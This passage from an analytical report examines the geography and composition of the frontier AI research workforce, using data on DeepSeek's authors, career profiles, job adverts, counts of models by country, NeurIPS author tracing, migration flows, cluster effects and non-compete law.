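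When OpenAlex merges two people with the same name, it credits the DeepSeek author with the other person's foreign career, which makes the workforce look more international than it is. This error and the missing records together suggest that well over half of DeepSeek's authors, perhaps as many as two-thirds, have worked only in China. The findings about small groups deserve less confidence. The 2026 update says that length of stay in the United States did not predict whether people remained there, but only 13 people had spent five years or more in the country, and a few mistaken identities could reverse the result.

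### A core of about 30, or about 80

Only 31 people are credited on every paper, and that number depends heavily on one of the papers.

DeepSeek-Coder-V2 has only 39 authors, and nobody could join the Key Team without being one of them. Thirty of the team's 31 members are on its title page (Yanhong Xu is the exception), which leaves nine other authors. Anyone who was on exactly four of the five papers, including Coder-V2, must be among those nine. Fifty people were on exactly four papers, so at least 41 of them missed only Coder-V2. If the study had left out that specialised coding model, the Key Team would have had between 72 and 81 members.

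A less strict rule for counting recurring authors, meaning people credited on all or nearly all of a lab's main reports, gives a similar answer. 81 people are credited on at least four of the five DeepSeek papers, which is more than a third of everyone the lab had credited by early 2025.

It is also unclear how the group could have stayed at 31. Members must be on every paper, so adding papers cannot enlarge the group. Fuli Luo, who was in the Key Team in 2025, is not on the V3.2 or V4 list, and Xu is still missing from Coder-V2. By name, at most 29 of the original 31 can be on all seven papers. The update may have matched names differently and found two people the first study missed.

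The total of 356 is also puzzling, because the V3.2 and V4 lists alone contain roughly 350 different names, which leaves little room for people who were only on the earlier papers. The update mentions a stricter rule for including authors, which may explain it. The rough picture still holds, since 29 of the original 31 are on the Coder-V2, V3.2 and V4 lists, making the group unusually stable for a young company in a competitive industry.

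### What the core can tell us about influence

Someone who has worked on seven models in a row has probably learned a lot that isn't in any paper, such as which promising ideas fail at large scale. Other companies seem to value this knowledge. At least four of the original 31 have left DeepSeek. According to 冯, Luo now runs Xiaomi's MiMo lab, Chong Ruan became chief scientist of a self-driving company, Guo helps lead work on agents at ByteDance, and Wang went to Tencent. Three of the four moved straight into senior positions, which suggests that members of the core have scarce expertise.

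It also goes with long service, and the two are hard to separate. A researcher who joined in 2025 and designed the most important part of V4 could not be on all seven papers, but someone who joined in 2023 and has maintained the same software since would be, if DeepSeek's practice is to credit the whole team. As a rough check, the paper on hyper-connections has 20 authors, of whom about seven are in the Key Team, going by surnames and initials. Most of the people credited with that architecture are therefore from outside the Key Team, and most of the Key Team is not credited on it.

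People who work on infrastructure are hard to classify. Chenggang Zhao, one of the 31, is the lead author of DeepGEMM, a program that multiplies matrices quickly on Nvidia chips. Such work makes training cheaper but doesn't determine what the model is rewarded for. Zhao also appears to be an author of the load-balancing and hyper-connections papers, however. The two kinds of work overlap because an architecture is only useful if it runs efficiently, and people who know the hardware can tell colleagues which designs are practical. Leaving out everyone who worked on infrastructure would therefore remove some of the architects.

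Senior managers may be listed out of courtesy or because they made the most important decisions. Either reason could explain why Hassabis is on the Gemma 4 list. Either could also explain why Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder and chief executive, is in the Key Team and is listed last on the hyper-connections paper, a position researchers often reserve for the head of a group.

For Liang, there is some evidence from outside the author list. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* translates a report by the Chinese news outlet 36Kr, in which an insider describes disagreements in mid-2025 about the direction of training. According to the insider, Liang made his own demands, and the staff who had to carry them out struggled to reach a compromise. The V4 author list puts Liang between Wen Liu and Wenjie Pang.

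## Where the work is done: career profiles, job adverts and counts of models

Author lists name the people behind a model but rarely the city where each of them works. Career profiles, job adverts and counts of models by country can help show where they work, though these sources cover different groups. The profiles cover the wider talent pool, which is spread over dozens of cities. The adverts and model counts are more closely tied to frontier work, and they suggest it happens in far fewer places.

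### The wider talent pool

Interface's *Talent in, Talent out* (2026) maps about 1.6 million people in AI-related jobs as of September 2025. Interface, a European think tank, used data from Revelio Labs, a company that collects public career profiles, and sorted the people into three tiers. Tier 0 consists of people who know about AI but don't build it in their jobs. Tier 1 consists of software developers and data scientists. Tier 2 consists of AI researchers and engineers, who develop, apply or study deep learning, the family of methods behind every frontier model.

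San Francisco has 3.34 tier 2 people per 1,000 inhabitants. Seattle, with Amazon and Microsoft, has 2.81, and Amsterdam has 2.46. These densities are surprisingly close, given that Amsterdam has no frontier lab.

San Francisco stands out even less in absolute numbers. According to Interface, Bengaluru has over 207,000 AI professionals of all tiers, more than double any American city, so San Francisco must have fewer than about 104,000. Tier 2 makes up 14% of San Francisco's AI professionals (3.34 out of 23.86 per 1,000), or at most about 15,000 people. Germany has more than 17,000 people in tier 2 and ranks fourth in the world, close behind the United Kingdom, although no German company is among the leading developers of general-purpose models. Most people in tier 2 must therefore be doing work other than developing those models, such as training a vision system for a carmaker.

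The order of Germany and the UK also depends on the definition. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), counts people who have produced AI research, data or models. It lists 220,520 in the United States, 50,460 in India, 48,520 in Germany and 34,370 in the UK. The UK does not stand out as one of three special places on either measure.

Interface's tiers are also fairly noisy. A language model read each profile and assigned the tier, and it was right for 80 of the 100 profiles that people had classified by hand. With a test that small, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 71% to 87%. Errors of that size hardly affect a comparison between the United States and Germany, but they could easily affect one between Germany and the UK.

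A bigger problem for the three-place claim is that both datasets leave out China, so career data can't be used to compare it with California. Relatively few Chinese professionals use the networking sites where Revelio Labs gets its profiles, and Zeki Data, which supplies Stanford's figures, only identifies people outside China. Interface cites other research that puts the technology workforces of Beijing and Shanghai above 500,000 people, but that category is much broader than AI.

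*Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (Rathinam and Kinoshita, 2026) estimated that about 519,000 people in the United States were designing, training, adapting or deploying AI systems in March 2026. The researchers, who work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), also trained a program to recognise adverts for such jobs. It found 331,445 in 2025, about 0.8% of all American job adverts that year.

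To get from adverts to employees, they calculated

E = Σ (sᵢ × Nᵢ),

where Nᵢ is the number of people in occupation i and sᵢ is the share of adverts for that occupation that involve AI development. Since 2010 the share has been 94% for machine-learning engineers and 52% for data scientists. At the second rate, 100,000 data scientists would add 52,000 people to the total.

The formula assumes that, within each occupation, AI development makes up the same share of existing jobs as of adverts. Rathinam and Kinoshita did not test this assumption. If employers have recently shifted towards AI work, the formula will overestimate how many of their staff already do it.

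CSET also did not test the program on ordinary adverts, so the real error rate is unknown. In a trial with 108 adverts, the program wrongly accepted 7 of the 63 that were not for AI development. It accepted fewer than 1% of all adverts, so its general error rate must have been lower and the trial must have contained unusually hard cases.

The count depends more on the definition of an AI worker than on any of this. CSET's previous method counted whole occupations and would give nearly 28 million AI workers in the United States, 54 times the new figure. The new figure is still 40 to 90 times the estimate of 5,800 to 12,200 research staff at frontier labs worldwide, because it includes everyone who builds an AI feature for a bank or a hospital.

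A count by Zeki Data measures the labs' staff much more directly. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that Zeki tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten AI companies in August 2026. The count left out managers, interns and customer-facing staff, but it included everyone with the title "member of technical staff", which OpenAI and Anthropic give to many engineers who build products. The figure is therefore too high for research staff alone, though it makes the bottom of the 5,800 to 12,200 range look less likely.

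### Capable people outside the labs

We can't tell from the size of the wider pool how many people in it could do the kind of research that labs need. Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026), in *How much technical talent is there?*, looked for such people in IT consultancies, which build and run computer systems for other companies. They wanted to know whether consultancies could take on technical work in AI safety.

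One study screened 2,121 organisations and found 403 that offered machine-learning services, with 3.27 million employees between them. Using LinkedIn profiles, it estimated that 1,121 of these employees, or about one in 2,900, were capable of technical machine-learning research, with an 80% interval of 252 to 3,165. About half of the 1,121 worked at organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees. The method found none at 126 of the 403 organisations.

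The interval is wide because the method has to find very rare people. In tests on profiles that two people had rated by hand, it recognised 79% of the qualified people and correctly rejected 92.6% of the others. Wrongly accepting 7.4% of 3.27 million people would produce about 242,000 false positives. Schons and colleagues therefore had to include a prior, an assumption made before looking at the profiles about how common qualified people are at a firm.

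By Bayes' rule, a positive result multiplies the odds that someone is qualified by 0.79 / 0.074, or about 10.7. If one in 1,000 people at a consultancy is qualified, the odds rise from 1:999 to about 1:94, so someone the method accepts still has only a 1% chance of being qualified. At a lab where 40% of staff are qualified, the same result raises the chance to 88%.

This largely explains a strange result for Anthropic. When Schons and colleagues tried the method on well-known AI companies, they estimated that only 9 of Anthropic's 2,000 employees were researchers, with a range of 1 to 26. They had used a prior suited to consultancies, and they had not used a language model to read individual Anthropic profiles, so the method relied on keyword searches alone. They describe the result as implausibly low. If 15% to 35% of Anthropic's staff did research, the correct number would be 300 to 700.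 The estimates for Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia were also too low.

The same weakness affects part of the main result. The data that language models could read excluded companies with more than 50,000 employees. The 20 largest consultancies contribute an estimated 401 (range 57 to 1,474) of the 1,121 people. The estimates for smaller firms are more reliable.

Schons and colleagues also gave eight organisations, some from outside their sample of consultancies, three days to program a method for making a model forget selected data in stages. Three scored above 90% and received a recommendation, two received a conditional one and three received none. This shows that some people outside the labs can do difficult machine-learning work to a high standard.

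The trial doesn't show that a thousand consultants could replace a lab's researchers, because somebody else had already chosen the method. Even the best consultancies, which had the expertise and labour for the task, preferred an outside researcher to set the direction. A three-day exercise also can't show whether a person could run a training job on many thousands of chips, which few people outside the labs have had the chance to learn.

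The 1,121 people amount to between a tenth and a fifth of the estimated research staff at frontier labs. But consultancies are only one part of the economy, and the study did not try to count capable people at universities, chip companies or investment funds.

### Two counts of models

Counting models avoids the gap in the career data, because Chinese companies announce their models publicly. Stanford HAI credits the United States with 50 notable models in 2025, China with 30, South Korea with 5, and the UK, Canada, France and Hong Kong with one each. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a study of concentration in the AI supply chain, puts China ahead, with 79 of 2025's 164 models compared with 68 for the United States.

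| | Stanford HAI, 2025 | Akimitsu, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 68 |
| China | 30 | 79 |
| South Korea | 5 | among the other 17 |
| Other places | 4 (one each) | among the other 17 |
| Concentration index by country | about 4,330 | about 4,040 |

Both counts use data from Epoch AI, so the disagreement comes from which models each one includes and how it assigns them to countries. Stanford HAI uses Epoch's list of notable models, which Epoch's staff choose by hand for advancing the state of the art, historical importance or frequent citation. The list has 95 models for 2025. Akimitsu's sample of what the study calls frontier models is much larger, with 49 more Chinese models than Stanford's count but only 18 more American ones. Chinese companies publish many models openly and in several versions, so a less selective list probably raises China's share.

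The two counts also assign countries differently. Stanford HAI credits a model to every country where at least one author's institution is based, so a model with authors in two countries counts twice. Akimitsu uses the developer's nationality. This difference can't explain China's lower number in Stanford's count, since double-counting can only raise a country's total. Timing may explain some of it, because Stanford used Epoch's data from 12 February 2026, Akimitsu used a version from July, and Epoch keeps adding older models that it missed.

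Neither count measures quality or use. Akimitsu reports that in July 2026 Chinese open models accounted for about 66% of activity on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. But people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly don't go through OpenRouter, so this share is weak evidence about the market as a whole.

### The concentration index by country

By Akimitsu's counts, China has 48.2% of the models and America has 41.5%. The squares of these shares are 2,320 and 1,719, which add up to about 4,040. The other 17 models would add only 6 points if each came from a different country, and 107 if they all came from one. About 2.5 countries with equal shares would produce an index of 4,040.

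Stanford's figures give almost the same result. The seven places listed share 89 credits, so the index is 10,000 × (50² + 30² + 5² + 4 × 1²) / 89², or about 4,330. The index measures how unevenly the models are divided among countries, not which country leads, so two studies with different leaders can have similar indexes. Concentration is much lower by developer. Akimitsu gives an index of around 490 for 2025, equivalent to about 20 developers of equal size.

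Akimitsu also reports that the index by country rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026. The 2023 and 2025 values are based on 121 and 164 models, but the 2026 value is based on only 23, from January to July. A split of 16, 6 and 1 models among three countries would give the 2026 value: (256 + 36 + 1) / 23² × 10,000 = 5,539. Moving one model from the first country to the second would lower the index to 5,198.

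If the countries' true shares were still those of 2025, one of the two leading countries would have at least 16 of the 23 models only about 4% of the time. An incomplete list is a more likely explanation than a real change in shares. At the pace of 2025, there would have been about 96 models by the end of July. Epoch had probably not yet added most of them, and the ones it adds first may not be typical. Akimitsu calls the 2026 value provisional. Without that value, the index rose by about 1,060 points between 2023 and 2025, well under half of the reported increase.

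### How much of the American work is in the Bay Area

Companies with headquarters in the San Francisco Bay Area made nearly all of America's notable models in 2025. In Stanford HAI's tally by organisation, OpenAI has 19, Google 12, Anthropic 7, xAI (now SpaceXAI) 5, Meta 3 and Nvidia 2. That makes 48, against a national total of 50. But the people who did the work may be far from headquarters, and Google's 12 include DeepMind's models.

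Job adverts show where the work is done. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026), in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, put about 85% of the openings at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in San Francisco. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's earlier study of the same four labs, in which Denain and Hutcheson reported that 48% of Anthropic's sales openings and 45% of OpenAI's were outside the United States. Those overseas sales jobs made up 15% of all Anthropic's openings and 13% of OpenAI's, so an 85% share for San Francisco would leave almost no other openings in New York, Seattle or London. The 85% may include every advert that mentions San Francisco among several cities, or it may cover only some types of job.

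Research jobs are probably even more concentrated than that. OpenAI's careers page listed 750 openings in August 2026, including sales and support jobs in cities from Dublin to Tokyo. Thirty of the openings had titles beginning with "research engineer", "research scientist", "researcher" or the abbreviation "RE/RS", and all but one of these were in San Francisco. The exception was in London. The San Francisco jobs included one on the model's personality and behaviour and another on reinforcement learning, so nearly all the people OpenAI was hiring to work on training objectives would be in one city.

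Adverts only show where a lab is growing, and OpenAI is just one lab. Even so, at least four-fifths of American frontier research probably takes place in the Bay Area. Seattle and New York have many people in the wider pool but few of the jobs that shape a frontier model.

The Bay Area's share of the world's frontier research staff is lower. If it has 90% of the research staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, 80% at Meta's lab and half at DeepMind, the earlier headcount estimates imply that around 55% of the total work there (about 3,200 of 5,800 people in the low case and 6,600 of 12,200 in the high case). Changing DeepMind's proportion to a third or two-thirds moves the result to about 49% or 63%. The true share is probably somewhat smaller, because the totals leave out ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, which also trains large models.

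### Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai

China's frontier work takes place in three main cities, though the popular claim counts the country as a single place. Wu and colleagues collected the job adverts of DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba in June 2026. Of the adverts that gave a location, 63% named Beijing and 93% named at least one of Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai.

Hangzhou has a larger role when we count models. Stanford HAI credits Alibaba with 11 notable models in 2025, DeepSeek with four and Ant Group with one, and all three have their headquarters in Hangzhou. Beijing organisations have up to 14: four from Tsinghua University, three each from ByteDance, Moonshot and Z.ai, and one from Baidu. Some of these may be joint projects counted twice. Shanghai has two, both from MiniMax.

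Counting adverts probably understates Hangzhou's role because it gives more weight to companies that hire a lot of people. DeepSeek had only 47 of the 1,604 adverts, or 3%, although its models have had far more influence than that share suggests. Alibaba may also employ many people in Beijing whose models we count under Hangzhou when we go by headquarters. Hangzhou and Shanghai are less than 200 kilometres apart, so it might be more accurate to speak of two centres, one in Beijing and one around Shanghai.

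China belongs in the claim whichever count we use, because it has between a third and a half of the models. Taking quality into account doesn't change this much. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Micah Hill-Smith, who heads the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, as saying in August 2026 that one or two Chinese labs had models ahead of the strongest one Google had released. It also quotes several DeepMind engineers who were unhappy with their company's progress.

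### The United Kingdom without Google DeepMind

The UK's place is much weaker. The 2023 edition of the AI Index credited it with 8 models, but the UK had only one in 2025. That put it level with Canada and France and behind South Korea, which the popular claim leaves out.

Stanford's count probably understates how much work happens in London. It credits the UK with any model that has at least one author at a British institution, and DeepMind's London staff work on Gemini, yet the UK got credit for at most one of Google's 12 notable models. Reports on Gemini usually give authors' affiliation as Google or Google DeepMind without naming an office, so Epoch may have counted the models as American.

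The UK's share is larger when measured by headcount. If 1,000 to 2,000 of DeepMind's roughly 6,000 people work in the UK, and 40% to 70% of those do research, the lab has about 400 to 1,400 research staff there. That would be around a tenth of the estimated world total. Fortune (2026) reports that a union bid would cover about 1,000 people connected with DeepMind's London office, which gives some support to the 1,000 estimate. But the union and Google disagree about which staff to include, so this is not a count of everyone who works there.

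Most of the UK's remaining frontier research also belongs to American companies. OpenAI had roughly 200 people in London in April 2026, perhaps half of them in research, and FutureSearch says Anthropic is preparing space for 800. One exception is Ineffable Intelligence, which David Silver founded in London after leaving DeepMind, where he led work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo. It raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round but is too new to have changed the balance. Without DeepMind, the UK would probably have a few hundred frontier researchers and no obvious claim to be one of the three places where this work is done.

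DeepMind's share of research and engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% three years later, according to the Zeki figures that Nolan reports. The number of people it hired there probably fell less, by about 30% if hiring in the region grew at the industry-wide rate of 23% a year. Other companies, including Anthropic and the French lab Mistral, accounted for the growth. This shift makes the region less dependent on DeepMind without reducing British research's dependence on American owners.

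Within DeepMind, authority has moved to California faster than staff have. *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) announced the change of leadership on 5 August 2026. Demis Hassabis, who works in London, gave up day-to-day control and became chairman, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over, reporting to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Kavukcuoglu had moved to Google's headquarters in Mountain View within the previous year and taken oversight of Gemini with him, according to The Next Web's *Google just moved its AI crown from London to California*. The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) also describes leadership concentrating in Mountain View, and adds that Google still regards London as an important hub.

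Three engineers at DeepMind told Nolan that power was shifting to Mountain View, and one called it a small step in a gradual trend. A Google spokesperson disputed this, saying that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London and that the lab would keep its research autonomy. Both accounts could be accurate, since a lab can keep most of its managers in one city while the person in charge of its main model works in another. Google doesn't publish how many people work on Gemini in each office, so outsiders can't tell how much of the model's design still happens in London.

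## Where researchers trained, and why they gather in few places

The United States hosts more frontier research than any other country, but most of its AI researchers took their first degree elsewhere. Only 34% of the US-based authors at the field's leading conference in 2025 had taken theirs in the United States, according to Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race*. The country's position therefore depends on researchers continuing to arrive and stay. Studies that trace conference authors are the best evidence on whether they do. Economists have also studied why people who move tend to end up in the same few cities.

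### How to trace a conference's authors

The conference is NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), which accepts about a quarter of submitted papers. MacroPolo, a think tank that closed in 2025, treated researchers with accepted papers as roughly the top fifth of the field. Its *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* explains that staff drew 186 papers at random from the 2022 conference. For all 867 authors, they searched LinkedIn, personal websites and other public sources to find their first degree, highest degree and current employer.

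MacroPolo used the country of a researcher's first degree as a proxy for country of origin, so someone who left Shanghai for Berkeley at 18 counts as American. It recorded the country where each person worked separately from the country where their employer had its headquarters. A researcher in Tencent's American office counts as working in the United States for a Chinese company. Doctoral students count as working in the country where they are studying, so the figures for where authors work include many people who don't yet have a job.

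MacroPolo gives a margin of error of 7 percentage points at 95% confidence. For a share near one half, the usual formula is

1.96 × √(0.25 / n),

where n is the sample size. This gives 7.2 points for 186 and 3.3 for 867, so MacroPolo must have used the number of papers. That was the cautious choice. Co-authors often work in the same department, so 867 authors on 186 papers tell us less than 867 authors picked one by one.

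### China overtakes the United States

MacroPolo studied the conferences of 2019 and 2022. Damien Ma, who used to run MacroPolo, and Binyi Yang published a third edition, *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, for the Carnegie Endowment in September 2026. They used AI tools to help trace 10,280 of the 25,677 authors at the 2025 conference. Their 2022 figures come from a larger sample than MacroPolo's.

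| | 2019, MacroPolo | 2022, MacroPolo | 2022, Carnegie Endowment | 2025, Carnegie Endowment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors traced | 675 | 867 | 3,153 | 10,280 |
| Work in the United States | 59% | 42% | 46% | 34% |
| Work in China | 11% | 28% | 27% | 41% |
| First degree from the United States | 20% | not given | 20% | 13% |
| First degree from China | 29% | 47% | 46% | 57% |
| Share of Chinese graduates who work in China | 37% | not given | 57% | 69% |

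The two samples from 2022 differ by four percentage points on the American share, which gives a rough idea of the noise. The changes between conferences are much larger.

The share of people with a first degree from China who stay in the country has been growing for a long time. MacroPolo (2019) estimated that about three-quarters of 2,800 Chinese authors from the previous decade were outside China, including some 1,700 in the United States.

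China's share of authors also rose because its universities produced more of them. The share of authors who trained in China and stayed there rose from 26.4% in 2022 (46.3% who trained there × 57% of those who stayed) to 39.6% in 2025 (57.4% × 69%). It would have reached 32.7% if only the share who trained in China had changed, and 31.9% if only the share of those who stayed had changed. The two changes therefore contributed about equally, and American visa policy can have had little to do with the rise in the share who trained in China.

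The American share fell while the conference grew from 9,617 authors to 25,677 in three years, so the decline doesn't mean that researchers left. If the traced authors are typical, the number based in the United States roughly doubled, from about 4,400 to 8,700, while the number in China quadrupled, from about 2,600 to 10,500. Even the number of Chinese graduates working abroad more than doubled.

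American institutions now depend more on these graduates. The graduates made up 38% of top researchers at US organisations in 2022, according to a figure from MacroPolo's parent institute cited in KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise politics*. The Carnegie Endowment found that their share had risen by four percentage points by 2025.

Sampling error is negligible with 10,280 people, but the sample isn't random because it includes only authors with structured profiles of their education and employment. Hindustan Times notes that it over-represents universities and under-represents companies. China leads by seven points among the 40% of authors whom Ma and Yang traced. If the United States led by five points among the other 60%, the two countries would be about level overall.

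Ma and Yang think the skew does not change the direction of the American and Chinese results. Praas, Balland and colleagues (2025) avoided this sampling problem by looking at all the papers accepted in 2024 and 2025. Their finding that China had become the largest contributor supports Ma and Yang's view.

The change of leader hardly affected concentration. Together, the two countries contributed 2,845 points (46² + 27²) to the concentration index by country in 2022 and 2,837 (41² + 34²) in 2025. About three-quarters of the authors now work in one of them. The United Kingdom has no comparable share in the data. Oxford has dropped out of the ranking of top institutions, while two universities in Singapore have entered the top twenty.

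### What happened to 100 researchers

Some American commentators fear that Chinese researchers will return home in large numbers and use skills learned in the United States to build a rival's models. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, tested this by following up researchers in MacroPolo's 2019 sample. Of the 675 authors in the sample, 100 had a first degree from China and were at a US institution at the time. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere.

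Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors. The other six were finishing doctorates or doing postdoctoral research. More than half of those at companies worked for seven of the largest, including Google, Meta and Nvidia.

Ten returns among 100 people in six years is about 1.7% of the group a year. With a group this small, the true six-year rate could be from about 5% to 18%, but even 18% would not be a mass return. The observed 10% is close to the historical pattern, since around 90% of Chinese researchers who came for doctorates used to stay long term.

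The ten may matter out of proportion to their number, because a country that loses only a tenth of a group can still lose much of the expertise needed to start a frontier lab. Two founded companies, two took leading roles at large technology firms and five became professors at leading universities. One founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and started Moonshot in 2023.

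Some researchers may also return later. Tech Buzz China and China Research Collective's *China AI Atlas*, an early-stage project, puts the usual delay at seven to ten years, and many of the 100 were probably still students in 2019. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (2025) uses later publications to track people who earned science and engineering doctorates at American universities from 1980 to 2019. Its result covers all nationalities and many fields, so we can't apply it directly to Chinese AI researchers, but it suggests that more of the 100 may leave beyond the 13 who had left after six years.

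The follow-up could include only people who had already come to America, so it doesn't show whether new researchers are still arriving. Sheehan and Zhuang worry more about a decline in arrivals, because a growing share of talented Chinese researchers never leave China. The Hoover Institution's studies of DeepSeek are consistent with this trend, since more than half of the traceable authors had worked only in China.

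### Fewer arrivals, but a large stock

The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017 and by 80% in the last year, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index. The data come from Zeki, whose records cover 658,000 people.

The chapter measures movement as net flow, which is arrivals minus departures, averaged over twelve months. Net flow to the United States peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and was 26.0 in 2025. The 2025 values are all twelfths of whole numbers (Canada's −7.08, for example, is −85/12), so they are almost certainly monthly averages. If so, the United States gained about 312 people in 2025, compared with about 3,900 in 2022.

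The headline percentages also seem to describe net flow. If so, the number of arrivals may have fallen by much less than 80%. Suppose 1,000 people arrive each month and 870 leave, a net flow of 130. If arrivals then fall by 10% to 900 and departures rise to 874, the net flow falls by 80% to 26.

Slow profile updates may exaggerate the latest fall in net flow. When a profile has a gap, Zeki carries the last known country forward, according to Stanford HAI's appendix. Someone who moved from Toronto to Seattle in 2025 without updating their profile still counts as living in Toronto. This pushes the newest figures towards zero, and later editions may revise them. Slow updates are less likely to explain the decline between 2022 and 2024, which must have been about 60% if net flow then fell by another 80% in 2025.

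The United States can keep a dominant position with little net immigration because it already has so many people in the field. Stanford HAI counts 220,520 there, and net migration of 312 is 0.14% of that total. The total also changes as people in the country start publishing or building models, or stop working. If migration reversed and the country lost 3,900 people a year for five years, the total would shrink by 9%, other things being equal. It would still be four times as large as India's, the next largest in the data.

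Zeki leaves out China, so these figures can't show that America has more researchers than any other country. *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reports 52,000 AI researchers in China in 2024, up from fewer than 10,000 in 2015. That count probably uses a narrower definition than the American figure, so comparing the two would be misleading.

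The Carnegie data show a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States and a net loss of 1,729 for China. These figures compare where people took their first degree with where they work now, so someone who moved from Beijing to Pittsburgh in 2012 is part of the gain for 2025. The gain is therefore consistent with an annual inflow close to zero, because a fall in arrivals would take years to show up fully in this measure.

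Many American researchers begin as foreign students. Non-citizens earn nearly half of the AI-relevant doctorates at US universities, according to the Council of Economic Advisers. If fewer foreign students start doctorates this year, the labs will have fewer graduates to hire when that cohort would have finished.

American visa policy has mostly made things harder for newcomers. From 2018 on, Chinese students faced long delays and talk of a complete ban. A 2020 order barred some graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that support China's military. In September 2025, the US government added a $100,000 fee for new skilled-worker visas, mainly for people hired from abroad. The fee came too late to explain much of the fall in that year's figures. Restrictions that mostly affect newcomers fit the evidence fairly well, since most of the 100 researchers stayed but fewer people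 are coming.

Better jobs in China are another likely cause. InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026) reports Ma's view that pay there is now fairly close to Silicon Valley's. China has also adopted rules that let it stop citizens who break its export controls from leaving, in some cases for years. None of these studies separates the effect of visas from that of jobs, but Chinese jobs can't be the whole explanation, because India's net outflow has also shrunk sharply in Zeki's data.

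### What a researcher gains from a large cluster

Visa rules affect which country a researcher works in, but they don't explain why so many choose the Bay Area over Chicago or Atlanta. Economists have long suspected that inventive people become more productive when they work near others in the same field. This idea is hard to test, because able people may simply prefer certain cities.

Moretti (2021), in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, followed 109,846 inventors and compared the patents of the same person in clusters of different sizes. A cluster is all the inventors in one field in one city. The ten largest computer science clusters hold 69% of America's inventors in that field, and the largest is in the Bay Area. Inventors who moved to a larger cluster produced more and better patents.

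The main estimate is an elasticity of roughly 0.07, so doubling the size of a cluster raises an inventor's output by about 5% (2^0.07 = 1.05), and making it ten times as large raises output by about 17%. According to Moretti's 2019 working paper, the country would produce about 11% fewer patents a year if every city had the same number of inventors in each field.

These comparisons could still mislead if people tend to move just as their careers are taking off. A second test avoids this problem by looking at inventors who stayed put while their cluster shrank. Kodak, the dominant company in Rochester, New York, declined from 1996 to 2007. Moretti compared Rochester inventors at other employers with inventors in other cities and found that Kodak's decline had reduced the Rochester inventors' productivity by 20% to 32%, according to Route Fifty's *Why U.S. Tech Inventors Are So Highly Clustered*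 (2019).

The Rochester effect is surprisingly large. With an elasticity of 0.07, a cluster would have to lose more than 90% of its inventors for output to fall by 20%. Rochester's other inventors probably lost more than the inventors around them, perhaps including customers, suppliers and investors. The test is therefore better evidence that output falls when a cluster shrinks than of how much it falls.

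The main estimate suggests that AI researchers in a cluster a tenth the size of the Bay Area's would produce about 15% less than they would in the Bay Area. That loss would matter to a company in a close race, but good management or cheaper staff could make up for it, which may partly explain why DeepSeek can compete from Hangzhou. Patents are also a poor measure of work at frontier labs, which keep many of their best ideas secret. If ideas spread between labs mainly when people change jobs, the benefit of a cluster will depend on how easily people can move from one lab to another.

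### Non-compete agreements

A non-compete agreement stops an employee from joining a rival for some time after leaving. California has refused to enforce nearly all of them since 1872. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that this helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology companies around Boston, because engineers carried know-how from one company to the next.

Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer (2006), in *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley*, tested part of this with monthly data from a large government survey. They compared college-educated men in Silicon Valley's computer industry with similar men in computer clusters in other states. Working in the Valley raised the monthly rate of job changes within the industry by about 40% of the sample average. Computer clusters elsewhere in California had similar rates, which suggests the cause is state law rather than something peculiar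 to the Valley. But the same law covers Californians in other industries, and they didn't change jobs unusually often, so the law can't be the only cause.

Michigan provides evidence closer to an experiment, because the state repealed its ban on non-competes in 1985, apparently by accident, while reforming its antitrust law. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009) compared inventors there with inventors in states that still didn't enforce non-competes, before and after the repeal. Job moves in Michigan fell by about 8% relative to the other states. Marx, Singh and Fleming (2015) later found that enforcement also drove inventors from Michigan to states without it, especially inventors with the most influential work.

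The second result is the most relevant to location, because it shows a legal rule moving people between places. Such a rule may also be moving people between London and California. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had bound some of its British staff to non-competes of up to a year, which is a long time to be out of frontier research. OpenAI could not impose non-competes on the employees who left to start Anthropic in the same city.

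Employers in California have to rely on pay to keep people instead, which helps explain the size of Meta's offers to OpenAI staff in 2025. Those offers were also easier to accept because Meta's headquarters are within commuting distance of San Francisco.

Non-compete law can't explain why clusters form. Chinese law allows non-competes of up to two years if the employer pays compensation, yet Beijing has one of the world's densest concentrations of labs. The mobility studies cover ordinary engineers and inventors, mostly from before 2002. The effect of non-compete law could be larger for a few hundred people with very scarce expertise, but nobody has measured it for them.

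### Computing power and doctoral graduates

University researchers are spread over hundreds of towns, while frontier companies do their research in a handful of offices. When researchers move from universities to companies, the field therefore becomes more geographically concentrated, even if nobody prefers one city to another.

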